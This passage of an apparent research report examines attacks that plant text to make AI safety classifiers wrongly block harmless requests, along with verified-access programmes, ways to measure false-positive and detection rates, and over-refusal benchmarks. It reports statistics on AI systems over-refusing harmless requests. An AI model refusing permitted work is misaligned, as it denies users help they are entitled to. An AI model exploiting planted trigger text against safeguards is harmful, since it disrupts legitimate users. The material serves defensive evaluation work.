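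| Rate limits | Limit each account's requests or each document's refusals | Partly | Slows the attacker's preparation, but victims send normal numbers of requests |
| Replication | Run more copies of the safeguard | Only against stalling | Copies repeat wrong verdicts |
| Isolation between users | Count flags against one end user | Yes | That user may lose access, possibly for good |
| Client payment | Charge for refused requests | Not against planted text | The victims pay |
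| Reduced service | Answer with a weaker model | Yes | Worse answers, and some harmful requests get one too |

### Verified access as a user agreement

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a user agreement in Yu and Gligor's sense, though it protects the public more than it protects other users. Security professionals accept identity checks, account-security rules and, in most cases, data retention. In return, Anthropic relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

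| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals, on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations on enterprise or API plans | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations on enterprise or API plans, reviewed with the US government | None |

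Even with a two-day target, a security team has to apply before it needs the access. In most products, an administrator also has to assign the access after approval before the team can use it.

People on free plans can't join the programme, and independent penetration testers are limited to its lowest tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide evidence of recent work. Companies that sell security products need separate approval to use the relaxed safeguards for customers, and they can't yet get it for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. In the October 2026 version of the page, Anthropic added that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

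OpenAI also reviews applicants before giving them access to its equivalent, Daybreak. Individuals must be at least 18, and OpenAI considers factors such as their identity, their intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. They also need extra account security, which can involve a physical security key.

Verifying users' identities reduces ordinary false positives more than those an attacker induces, because the attacker's planted text doesn't come from the user. Verification may still help a little, because verified users can be given looser safeguards, which are harder for planted text to trigger.

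The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology safeguards still apply to everyone. The infected Python packages of June 2026 contained requests for help with biological weapons, so an analyst approved for malware work could still be blocked when inspecting them.

The two higher tiers also limit how many people in an organisation can have access. In Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until the number falls. A colleague who carelessly takes the organisation over the limit can therefore interrupt everyone's work without triggering a classifier.

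### Measuring resistance

To test how well a safeguard resists induced false positives, developers need to measure at least three rates: the ordinary false-positive rate, the false-positive rate under attack and the detection rate. The detection rate is necessary because a safeguard that blocks nothing has no false positives. Developers should also check that the safeguard still detects harmful requests when the attacker's text is added to them. A classifier trained to avoid the induced false positives might learn to ignore anything near that text, which would give jailbreakers an easy way past it.

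The adversarial false-positive rate means little unless the report also states what the attacker could see, where they put the attack text and how long they searched for it. The measured rate is a minimum, since a better search might find a more effective text. A safeguard that reasons at length also needs a test of delay. *From Shield to Target* uses the term "bounded availability" for the goal of reaching a verdict within a predictable limit on time and computation. A safeguard can meet that goal with a wrong verdict, so testing delay doesn't replace the other measurements.

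Averages can hide the people who are most affected. Suppose 2% of users work in security and have 10% of their harmless requests blocked, while everyone else has 0.3% blocked. If all users send equally many requests, the overall rate is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.3% ≈ 0.49%,

which looks fine. Developers mostly publish averages like this one, not rates for each group of users. Rates by topic are a partial substitute. On harmless questions close to forbidden topics, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found average refusal rates of 16.3% for hate and discrimination but only 3.3% for illegal activities. Someone researching discrimination would therefore have a much worse experience than the overall rate suggests.

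### Who refused, the classifier or the main model?

A developer also has to know whether the classifier or the main model is refusing the requests. Changing the classifier's threshold or retraining the main model won't help if the other component is responsible.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, showed that anyone who runs the system can separate the two at almost no cost. When the classifier blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never asks the main model. Counting exact copies of that message gives the classifier's refusals, and a judge model can identify refusals among the remaining answers. The classifier's share is then

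classifier refusals / (classifier refusals + main model refusals).

Researchers put a text classifier called WildGuard in front of two open models, sent 100 harmful requests in each test, and calculated WildGuard's share of all the requests that were blocked or refused. When the harmful request was in an image, WildGuard blocked nothing, so its share was 0%. When the request was disguised as code or formal logic, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 and the main models refused another 34 to 44, so its share was 41% to 45%. When the researchers let WildGuard read the original request behind the disguise, which a real safeguard couldn't do, it blocked 98, for a share of 99%.

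These shares come from harmful requests, so they don't show what causes false positives, though the same counting method works on harmless requests. In the same study, two text classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked none of the 200 harmless requests presented as images and none of the 100 harmful ones, because neither could read images. A false-positive rate of zero can therefore mean that the classifier couldn't read the requests, which is a reason to measure the detection rate on the same kind of input.

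The share of harmless requests blocked also depended on which ones were tested. For text, the study's figures imply that WildGuard blocked about 13% of ordinary harmless requests but 78% of those chosen to look dangerous.

Some evaluations still count a block by the provider's content filter as a refusal by the model. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research, is one example. It also includes 15 requests that a model ought to refuse, which helps identify models that answer everything.

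Fallback can also hide false positives from an evaluator who checks only whether an answer arrived, because the user gets an answer even when the first model's classifier blocks the request. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation tool, Inspect, records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

### Do over-refusal benchmarks include an attacker?

Most over-refusal benchmarks collect harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, for example, includes a question about how to avoid "bombing" a test at school. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4% on XSTest for its classifier. This figure measures ordinary false positives on difficult requests, since nobody has added trigger text to the requests.

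*BioTIER* (2026) summarises several other benchmarks. OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that those that blocked more of the toxic requests also tended to reject more of the harmless ones. FORTRESS includes adversarial prompts that seek harmful answers, and pairs them with harmless counterparts to measure over-refusal. It does not test what happens when an attacker tampers with someone else's harmless request.

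A good score on one false-positive benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Models' results on SSP-Bench, which generates new questions, had a weak negative correlation with their results on XSTest. Since results on these two tests of ordinary false positives differ this much, neither test is likely to be good at predicting false positives under attack.

An exception is *AgentDojo* (2024), which tested planted text meant to make an agent stop working, including a plain request to stop, swear words and a warning that the material was illegal. None of these disrupted the agent more than an ordinary hijacking attempt did, and some disrupted it less. The test measured whether the agent still did its job, so it doesn't give a safeguard classifier's adversarial false-positive rate. A benchmark for that rate could add planted text to the harmless requests in XSTest or OR-Bench, under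 several fixed levels of attacker access.
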